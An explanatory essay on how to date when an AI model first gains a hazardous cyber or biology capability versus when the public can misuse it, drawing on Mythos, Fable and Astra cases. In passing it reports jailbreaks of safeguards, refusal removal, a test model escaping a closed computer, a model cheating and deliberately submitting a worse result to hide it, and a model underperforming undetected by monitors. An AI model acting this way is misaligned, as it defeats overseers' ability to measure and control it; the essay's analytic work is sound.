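# When an AI model first has a hazardous capability, and when the public can misuse it

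## What does it mean for a model to have a capability its users cannot reach?

A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or producing a biological weapon. A developer can keep a model with such a capability for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use it, and when it releases the model, it usually adds safeguards meant to stop the public from using the capability. The capability therefore has at least two dates, the date a model first has it and the later date when the public can use it. The two are easy to confuse because most people first hear of a model when it goes on sale.

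For example, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with them, describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners who defend critical software, and lifts the relevant safeguards for them. Anyone can use Fable 5, but a weaker model answers requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology.

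### What the weights contain

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text should follow. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step to improve its output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Anthropic keeps its file private, so customers send requests over the internet and get only the answers back.

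Developers save working copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at various points in its training. Capabilities mostly build up from one snapshot to the next without any visible signal, so a developer learns that one has appeared only by testing for it. Anthropic tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used early snapshots of Mythos 5 to examine the model's hacking skills.

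A model acquires much of what it can do, including dangerous capabilities, in the first stage of training, when it processes an enormous quantity of text. A second stage, post-training, turns it into a usable assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of how to respond to dangerous requests. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, lists "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" among the ingredients of post-training. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but it mostly affects whether the model will answer and leaves its ability to answer largely in place.

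Evidence that refusal training leaves dangerous capabilities in place comes from people who undo the training. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* presents software that removes refusals from open-weight models, either by fine-tuning (a further, usually short, round of training) or by suppressing the part of the computation that produces them, and then measures what the modified model can do. On Llama-3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, larger models showed greater dangerous capabilities once refusals were removed, which would be surprising if refusal training had erased those capabilities. Llama-3 is old and weak by current standards, so the finding is more informative about how refusal training works than about how much capability it conceals in today's best models.

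A refusal on its own is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted selected weights from models. Some of the pruned models then refused nearly everything to do with harmful content, even requests to explain why it was harmful. The researchers could not tell from these refusals whether the models had lost the underlying abilities or still had them behind what the paper calls a "refusal gate". To find out, they used prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's answer so that the model continues from there.

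### The safeguards outside the weights

The remaining safeguards operate between the user and the model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Account checks determine who can use the model and on what terms. Monitoring means keeping records of use and searching them for misuse that would not be evident from any single request.

Fable 5's classifier for cyberattacks works in two stages. A probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user gets a notice. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal by default. Other classifiers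 cover biology and chemistry, work on building rival frontier models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic acknowledges in its launch post that it set the classifiers cautiously. Most biology and chemistry questions go to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, though fewer than 5% of sessions trigger any classifier.

For monitoring, the company announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Business customers disliked this. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that under a revised scheme, customers store the records on their own cloud services, where Anthropic's software scans them.

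None of these outer layers alters the weights, and a developer can leave one off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a disclosure in one of Anthropic's risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors gave feedback on models, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. These figures do not indicate how many of the exchanges, if any, had a harmful purpose. The case shows that one route to a model can have a classifier while another has none.

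Fable 5's safeguards appear to block much of the hacking ability that Anthropic measured in Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In one test, Mythos 5 had to turn crashes from an older version of Firefox into working exploits, in a simplified setting without the browser's outer defences. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8, the model that answers in Fable 5's place, succeeded in 8.8%. In ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives a hacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

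That conclusion holds for users who do not try to evade the classifiers. UK AISI's testers did try, and within a few hours they had a bypass, often called a jailbreak, that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not yet get it to complete a long one reliably. The bypass did not change the model's weights, so the model already had any capability the testers drew out.

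### Helpful-only models

If refusals can mask ability, a developer that wants to know how dangerous its model is has to test a version that does not refuse. The developer can make this version, called a helpful-only model, by leaving out the refusal training or by training the refusals away afterward. Anthropic found that some of its tests on known biological weapons were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so it ran them on a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5. The tests on novel weapons mostly posed scientific problems that looked harmless, and the ordinary version was enough for the automated ones.

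Few people have access to a helpful-only model. Zhao and Dong (2025) write in *Jinx* that the leading AI companies commonly use such models internally but outside researchers cannot get them, so the pair built their own from open-weight models. Some people outside the developers do get access. Participants in Anthropic's weapons exercises, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, generally worked with an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5. Anthropic also lets some external evaluators test versions without harmlessness training.

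Helpful-only models seem to hold back at times, although Zhao and Dong write that they never refuse. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, most of them from the helpful-only variant, and a researcher then read the nine that stood out. In six, the variant had considered refusing before going ahead. In two, it had reasoned that it should not try too hard to get a pathogen's DNA past the screening that synthesis companies use. Anthropic thinks this made little difference to its results and may well be right, but it says it never directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model. Results from a helpful-only model are therefore better read as a lower bound on what the weights can do.

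Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, unlike the helpful-only version. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, which spans 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time without any outer safeguards, and Fable 5 scored 96.94%. Partners get Mythos 5 without particular classifiers, initially those for cybersecurity.

### When did this capability arrive?

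Companies use capability thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs. These are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or security become necessary. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found them in nine of twelve published company policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A model reaches Anthropic's upper cyber threshold, Tier 2, if it can carry out cyber operations entirely by itself and develop new means of attack as it goes. It reaches Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

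These thresholds describe a model's underlying ability. Anthropic discusses its models and its safeguards separately in its February 2026 Risk Report, and in the system card it calls the result without safeguards the most relevant to its risk assessment. It treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that nobody can be fully confident of this, and places the model below Tier 2. Since Fable 5 has the same weights, both judgements apply to it too, whatever its users can get it to do.

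The ability to turn a browser crash into a working exploit more often than not arrived at different times for different people. Claude Mythos Preview had it before Mythos 5, succeeding in 70.8% of attempts on the Firefox test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The ability therefore dates from some earlier snapshot, before that internal use began. Defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted partners, got it in April 2026, when they received Mythos Preview. For everyone else, a model with the ability became available on 9 June, but classifiers blocked access to the ability, and anyone who asked Fable 5 for an exploit that day got Opus 4.8's attempt instead. In that sense it had not reached the public,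 except perhaps for people with the skill and patience to find a bypass.

Permission can also be withdrawn without any change to the weights. Quartz (2026) reported a shutdown only days after the launch. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 27 June the US government had restored trusted users' access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained restricted. Some models never get a public release date. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) described an internal Anthropic model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that the company did not intend to release.

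Two of these dates matter most. One is the first day a developer has a model that meets the threshold, judged with its safeguards off and after a serious effort to draw out its full ability (called elicitation). The other is the first day ordinary people can in practice get the dangerous help, whether through an unprotected release, a reliable way around the safeguards, or another developer's open-weight model. Announcements, staff use, partner access and public release mostly fall between the two.

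METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes the case that a model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, through theft, misuse by employees or AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended. Public release is accordingly only one of the decisions that a developer, or a government watching it, has to time. There are four:

- how strongly to protect the weights against thieves;
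- what rules to set for staff and for the model's use inside the company;
- when to prepare for the day the capability leaves the company's control, because someone steals the weights or another developer replicates the ability;
- when, and with which safeguards, to release the model to the public.

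## Which dates lie between the first capable model and public misuse?

Each of those four decisions needs a day to count from, and a single model has several possible ones. Journalists usually count from an announcement. For instance, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a gap of less than three months between Anthropic's decision to let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model and the launch of a public version. Anthropic's own staff got the model about six weeks before that period began.

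### Seven dates

Each set of seven dates applies to one hazardous capability at one threshold, so a model with two hazardous capabilities has two sets.

- The *capability-existence date* is the first day on which some developer holds a model that meets the threshold, with safeguards off and good elicitation.
- The *confirmation date* is the day on which the developer concludes, or announces, that the model meets the threshold or that it can no longer rule this out.
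- The *internal-use date* is the day on which the developer's staff get the model for ordinary work.
- The *limited-access date* is the day on which selected outside partners receive the model.
- The *public-release date* is the day on which anyone may sign up to use the model, usually with safeguards on.
- The *replication date* is the day on which another developer's model, in particular an open-weight one, reaches the same threshold.
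- The *public-misuse date* is the first day on which ordinary members of the public can in practice obtain the hazardous capability, by whatever route.

The public-misuse date arrives when someone could get the help by trying, even if nobody has caused any harm. The access interval is the time from the capability-existence date to the public-misuse date.

Outsiders can easily see only the public-release date. They learn of limited access when the developer or one of its partners talks about it, and of internal use only if the developer describes it. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the exact length of internal use is often unknown for models since GPT-4.

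Outsiders learn the confirmation date only when a company publishes what it has concluded. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In February, by contrast, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity when it released the model, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

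Outsiders can confirm that a second model has the capability if its weights are open, because anyone can download and test it, but not if a rival keeps the model private. They can only sometimes tell when the public could first misuse the capability. Anyone can date the release of an unprotected model, but a criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards has every reason to keep quiet about it. The date the capability first existed is the hardest to determine, since even the developer has to infer it from tests on saved snapshots of the model.

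These gaps in what outsiders can see bias any estimate of the access interval. An observer who learns late that a capable model exists will date the start of the interval too late and underestimate its length, while one who learns late of a private bypass will date the end too late and overestimate it.

The dates need not come in the order listed. Staff may use a model internally for weeks before anyone has tested it thoroughly enough to confirm the capability. Confirmation can even come before existence, because a developer may report that it cannot rule a capability out and later tests may show that the model lacked it. A stolen model can become public before its developer releases it. The first developer to announce a capability may also not have been the first to have it, in which case the existence date is that of a rival's unannounced model. But nobody can use, steal or release a capability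 before some model has it.

### The earliest of four events

The public-misuse date is the day on which the earliest of these four events happens:

1. a developer releases a model with the capability and without effective safeguards;
2. after a safeguarded release, someone finds a usable bypass;
3. a stolen copy of the weights spreads;
4. an equally capable open-weight model appears.

If U, B, S and O are the days of the four events, the public-misuse date is the earliest of them, P = min(U, B, S, O). An event that never happens is given an infinite date, so it doesn't affect the minimum.

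Safeguards are effective if they stop people from getting help at the level of the threshold, even if they let other things through. A bypass is usable if it yields that same level of help. UK AISI's bypass of Fable 5 extracted single answers, so whether it counts depends on whether the threshold concerns single answers or whole operations. A stolen copy counts only if it spreads, because a government that steals the weights and keeps them to itself has the capability while the public still does not. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026) mentions unauthorised access to Mythos through a third party's systems. Such access likewise becomes public access only if the intruders pass it on. An open-weight model counts if it reaches the threshold once someone has removed its refusals.

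The first two events can happen to any developer's model, so a careless rival can set the date for a careful company.

For example, suppose a developer has its first capable model in month 0 and releases it with working safeguards in month 4. In month 5 someone publishes a bypass, and in month 7 another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Nobody steals the weights or releases an unprotected version, so P = min(∞, 5, ∞, 7) = 5, and the access interval is five months. Month 4 does not enter the calculation because the safeguards still keep the public from using the capability then.

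If the developer never releases its model, there is nothing to bypass, and P = min(∞, ∞, ∞, 7) = 7. Keeping the model in-house delays public misuse by two months, until the open-weight model supplies the capability. If a bypass always appears a month after release, releasing in month 5 moves the public-misuse date to month 6, and releasing in month 6 moves it to month 7. Releasing even later doesn't move the date any further. If a stolen copy had begun to circulate in month 3, the date would be month 3 regardless of the developer's release plans.

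The rule gives only the first day the public can misuse the capability, so it can miss later changes in access. If the developer in the first version repairs the bypass after two weeks, the public-misuse date is still month 5, but the public then loses the capability until month 7. An estimate of the harm would have to include the days of access as well as the date access began.

### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

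Mythos Preview is the best-documented case, although it has no formal threshold whose crossing can be dated. Anthropic states in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The natural choice is to date the capability that Anthropic gave as its reason for withholding it: finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers, without a person directing the work.

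After early signs in training suggested a very capable model, Anthropic took the new step of holding the first deployable version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while only a small group tested it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security used that time to check whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic opened an early version for general internal use on 24 February 2026, which is the internal-use date.

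On 7 April, 42 days later, the company announced the model and gave access to a group of partners, about 50 organisations according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. That is the official date of limited access, but some outsiders had the model earlier. Nolan reported on 26 March, after a leak of unpublished drafts, that "early access customers" were already trying it, so limited access began no more than 30 days after internal use. Anthropic's confirmation date also precedes the announcement. One of the drafts, which became public only because someone had left a data store open, described the system as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities, so the company had largely reached that conclusion by late March.

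The first capable version existed before internal use began, because the version staff used had already been through a day of review. An earlier snapshot might have passed the same tests, so the existence date could be days or weeks before 24 February. Anthropic has not published the results that would establish it.

Calling 24 February the latest possible date also assumes that the version released to staff that day already had the capability. That is likely, but Anthropic's published results do not prove it. The company kept adjusting the training after February, partly in response to reckless behaviour it saw in internal use, and the strongest hacking results come from the final model or from snapshots that the system card does not date. The best evidence that the capability came early is a test in which a simulated user asked an earlier version, already in use by staff, to try to escape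 from a closed test computer, and it built a multi-step exploit to get onto the open internet. The system card does not say whether that was the February version or a later one, and escaping a test computer is easier than breaking a major browser.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after it began using Mythos Preview internally and 63 days after it announced that model. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company had been strengthening its safeguards since April until it judged them good enough for a general release. The public could use a Mythos-class model from 9 June, but this is not a public-misuse date, because classifiers passed requests for exploits to a weaker model. The 105 days also run from one model's first internal use to its successor's public release. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and Fable 5 has the weights of Mythos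 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. If nobody had by then leaked a copy, found a usable bypass or matched the model in open weights, the access interval was still running on 9 June.

Anthropic has since made part of the capability public. It says Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. Finding flaws and exploiting them therefore have separate public-misuse dates, and a single threshold for both will miss the earlier date.

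### What other published intervals measure

Figures for other models start and stop at different events, and people often quote them as if they were the same thing.

GPT-4 had the longest gap before public release. Maheshwari and colleagues put its internal use at roughly six months before the launch in March 2023. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, counts about seven months from August 2022, when OpenAI began to recruit outside experts to probe the model. Neither figure is an access interval in this section's sense, at least for hacking, because Understanding AI dates the time when language models started to become useful for attacks to the autumn of 2025.

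The usual figure for GPT-5's internal-only period is three weeks. Maheshwari and colleagues cite it as a sign that these periods have shortened since GPT-4, but they add in a footnote that it covers only the time METR had the model, and that OpenAI may have tested it for longer. The dates that miclchen gives support this. METR, working under contract, received its first version on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, about three weeks later. The model was released on 7 August. OpenAI's staff could have had it for several times those three weeks.

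OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and released it on 3 September, 28 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes it as the company's first model at that level. The model had the capability before 6 August, because the tests that led to the conclusion had run over the preceding days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", while OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company paused some of the model's training, which adds time without adding capability.

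The newest case, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, has no end date. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic's internal "Model 2" also has no end date.

| Model | Figure | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 6 to 7 months | internal use, or the recruiting of outside experts | public release, March 2023 |
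| GPT-5 | 3 weeks | METR's evaluation begins | METR's evaluation ends |
| GPT-5 | 28 days | METR's first version, 10 July 2025 | public release, 7 August 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | 42 days | internal use, 24 February 2026 | announcement and partner access, 7 April |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 105 days | internal use of the first model | safeguarded public release of the second, 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 days | OpenAI's conclusion, 6 August 2026 | start of release, 3 September |
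| GPT-6.1 Astra | none | no public date | OpenAI shelved the release |

### Are the intervals getting longer?

The table cannot settle this, since hardly any two rows measure the same stretch of time. Maheshwari and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, but they compare six months of internal use with three weeks of one evaluator's work, which makes the shortening look greater than the evidence can show. They also expect pressure in the other direction, because companies may grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research if competitors would benefit too. Understanding AI also says companies may come to routinely keep their best models for internal use, but it notes that when OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misinformation, the fear turned out to be exaggerated.

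The only directly comparable series is the time that outside evaluators get before a release. In miclchen's list, METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the testing firm SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. These periods show no clear trend. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The time evaluators get also depends as much on scheduling as on how long a company holds a model back.

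The average interval for released models is also too short, because it leaves out models that stay inside the company, whose intervals have no end. If companies are withholding more of their models, the published intervals are unlikely to show it.

A six-week head start also matters more when models are improving quickly. Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep with Mythos Preview, depending on where it placed the break. At that pace, models would improve as much in the 42 days before the announcement as they previously did in 78 to 181 days. Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level, and Anthropic says it does not know whether the trend will continue. Still, the capability gap between developers' models and publicly available ones could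 widen even if the delay stays the same. Current measurements do not show that the delays themselves are lengthening.

### Three hard cases

Some capabilities appear only after testers spend a lot on computing. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the model found several bugs, including one that was 27 years old. Understanding AI puts the computing cost at $20,000, or $20 a run. A tester who had paid for a single run could easily have missed the old bug and underestimated the model. When external testers tried an early snapshot on simulated networks, its performance was still rising when it reached their limit on tokens, the units of text for which users pay. They expected it to rise further with a higher limit.

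The definition handles this by asking for good elicitation, but it also needs to specify a budget. A model that meets a threshold on $20,000 per target may arrive months before one that meets it on $100, and either arrival date is a reasonable existence date if the budget is stated. The public-misuse date needs a budget too. A criminal gang can find $20,000 more easily than a curious teenager can, so the date comes earlier for the gang. Prices also fall over time. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and a price cut like this can bring a capability within reach of more people without any change in what the model can do.

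A capability may also help only people who are already experts. In one of Anthropic's biology trials for Mythos Preview, biology PhD graduates had to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies skills people already have. If "the public" means the average person, such a capability might never have a public-misuse date, however many experts use it.

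"Ordinary members of the public" is better read as people without privileged access, including a virologist who signs up with a credit card. The threshold then has to specify whose abilities it concerns, as Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, and CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns well-resourced teams working on novel weapons. Each has its own existence date and public-misuse date.

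Rewording a threshold can by itself change these dates. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, CB-2 covered any model able to "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than past ones. The company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, when it assessed Mythos 5, Anthropic required a model to substitute for scarce, world-class expertise. Read literally, the April wording gives an existence date in the past, for some older model. Under the June wording, Anthropic concluded that even Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A date for the CB-2 capability therefore means little without the version of the threshold used.

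The hardest case is a capability that no single model has. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview exploited crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview can also find flaws, so one model would have been enough. If it could not, neither model would meet a threshold for finding and exploiting flaws, but anyone who could run both would have the whole capability.

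In that case, it makes sense to date the combination as if it were one model. Its existence date is the first day one developer holds all the parts. Its public-misuse date is the day the last part becomes available to the public or, if several combinations would work, the earliest such day. Suppose members of the public can use a finder from month 2, a bypass gives them access to an exploiter in month 6, and an open-weight exploiter appears in month 9. The public-misuse date is month 6, when the first working pair is complete.

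If the parts of a hazardous capability come from two companies' models, each company can test its own model, correctly find that it lacks the full capability, and release it without special safeguards. Neither developer has the whole capability, so the first person able to assemble it is a customer with accounts at both companies. The access interval is then zero, and neither company would have had any warning from its tests.

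## How can the date of first capability be established?

Developers can determine when a model first had a hazardous capability only in retrospect. They save snapshots during training, test them with the safeguards off, and look for the earliest one that meets the threshold. Testing the released model is easier, but it doesn't show when the capability first appeared.

### Why the released model gives the wrong date

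A released model's score on dangerous tasks depends on whether the model can do them and on whether its safeguards block it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 80% of them, regardless of difficulty. It will score 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. If the developer then loosens the safeguards so that the model refuses only 10%, the score rises to 54%, although the model's ability has not changed. If a score of 50% counts as having the capability, an outside tester would date the capability to that update.

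The error can also make a stronger model look weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Someone who counted only the requests that got through, 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol, might conclude that Astra was worse at hacking. OpenAI's capability tests, which it ran with the access it gives to trusted defenders, show that Astra is more capable.

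Testing a helpful-only version of a model removes most of the refusals that would otherwise lower its score. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score that any of them reached. The highest score is a sensible basis for deciding how much protection the model needs, but dating the capability also requires knowing which snapshot got that score and when Anthropic saved that snapshot.

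Trials with human participants take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, after automated tests suggested that it was about as capable as the final model. If an early snapshot passes, the capability existed by the day the developer saved that snapshot, but if it fails, the final model may still have the capability.

### Dating between two snapshots

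Suppose a developer saves snapshots in weeks 2 and 6 of training and tests helpful-only versions of both. If only the second meets the threshold, the capability appeared after week 2 and no later than week 6. If the public-misuse date is week 20, the access interval is at least 14 weeks and less than 18. Week 4 is a reasonable single guess for the existence date, and it could be wrong by up to two weeks in either direction.

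If the developer kept snapshots from the weeks between, it can narrow the range by testing the one from week 4. If that snapshot passes, the capability appeared between weeks 2 and 4, and if it fails, between weeks 4 and 6. Each further test halves the range, so two tests in total narrow it to a week and five to less than a day. The developer can run the tests months later, because each result applies to the date it saved the snapshot. Only automated tests are cheap enough to repeat like this.

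Now suppose the developer first tests a snapshot at week 6, and it passes. Week 6 is then only the latest possible date for first capability. The capability could have appeared at any time since training began, so the access interval is between 14 and 20 weeks.

Claude Opus 4.6's failure does little to establish when Mythos Preview first had the capability. Opus 4.6 almost never turned Firefox crashes into working exploits, but Anthropic released it in the same month that staff received Mythos Preview. The company must therefore have been training the stronger model before it released the weaker one, and a Mythos Preview snapshot may already have had the ability by then.

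A pass is also better evidence than a failure. A model that passes can do the task, unless it cheated or had seen the answers, but a model that fails may just have been tested badly. Suppose the developer thinks the week-2 snapshot is equally likely to have the capability or lack it, and the test misses a real capability one time in five but never passes a model that lacks it. If the snapshot fails, the chance that it has the capability is still (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or one in six. Repeating the same test may not reduce that chance much, since a badly written prompt will probably fail again for the same reason.

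The method also assumes that once one model has a capability, later models keep it, but test scores don't always follow that pattern. In one of Anthropic's automated virology tasks, a score of 0.80 marks notable capability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Taken literally, these scores would mean that Mythos Preview gained the capability and Mythos 5 lost it. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip steps the marking scheme rewards, and does not believe that Mythos 5 knows less virology.

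### What a helpful-only test can still miss

Removing refusals does not fix weak elicitation. In one of Anthropic's AI-research tasks, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic counts a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached only 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but 427-fold with an experimental one. The weights were the same both times, so a developer that had only the standard scaffold would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not reach the 200-fold mark. The older Opus 4.5 had already reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold, so the test would have made the newer model look weaker.

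Measured capability also depends on the prompt. Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded at first, but after an automated search for a better prompt, it succeeded 9.2% of the time.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests, including 597 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts the grader had flagged, none of which came from the helpful-only version. In one, the final model had found the answers to a machine-learning task, used them to cheat, and deliberately submitted a worse result than it could have because a perfect one would look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central case of sandbagging, because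 the model was hiding its cheating and didn't appear to be trying to seem less able.

Checks like this work best when a model writes its intentions where a grader can read them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors catching it. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in general. Even so, clean transcripts are weaker evidence for Astra than for a model that could not evade the monitors this way.

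Some tests have become too easy to show whether a model has reached a higher threshold. Once every recent model gets close to full marks, the test can show only that the ability it measures arrived some time ago. Anthropic dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It still reports its AI-research tasks, but Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the top human marks on all of them, and the company says the suite can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

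Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version too, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

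When automated tests are no longer enough, developers rely on expert panels, trials with small groups and the opinions of their own staff. These can be informative, but it is hard to use them to date a capability.

### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic's trial for Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to establish when a model first has a hazardous capability. The company gave PhD-level biologists who were not experts in biological weapons 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six participants had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and twelve had the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. In five further runs, the helpful-only model worked alone with extra tools. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

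The protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says they were also significantly better than the internet-only group's. The model working alone averaged 4.0. Both Mythos Preview averages were well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic had decided to treat a result as notable. The best protocol had two critical failures.

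The groups are small, and the conditions varied. In an earlier trial, participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than those who later used Opus 4.6. They had four days to complete their hours, while the later groups had three. It seems unlikely that the newer model was the worse assistant, so differences between the groups of people probably moved the average by about one failure. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is only about twice that.

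The trial's result also conflicted with Anthropic's other evidence about CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. Mythos Preview passed both automated virology tasks and scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. More than a dozen experts tried to plan an attack with its help and rated the help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which Anthropic had set in advance as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. The expert ratings suggest that a CB-1 model existed no later than Mythos Preview, while the protocol trial suggests that none existed yet. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way and protected the model as though it had the capability.

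### Why the novel-weapons threshold stayed unclear

The CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 was closer. Under the June 2026 wording, a model has to stand in for scarce specialists, and Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could do this came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

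Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to the model cancelled the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that reading, but six pairs is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate. Experts who tested the model on weapons scenarios also called it the strongest they had evaluated, and some said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do.

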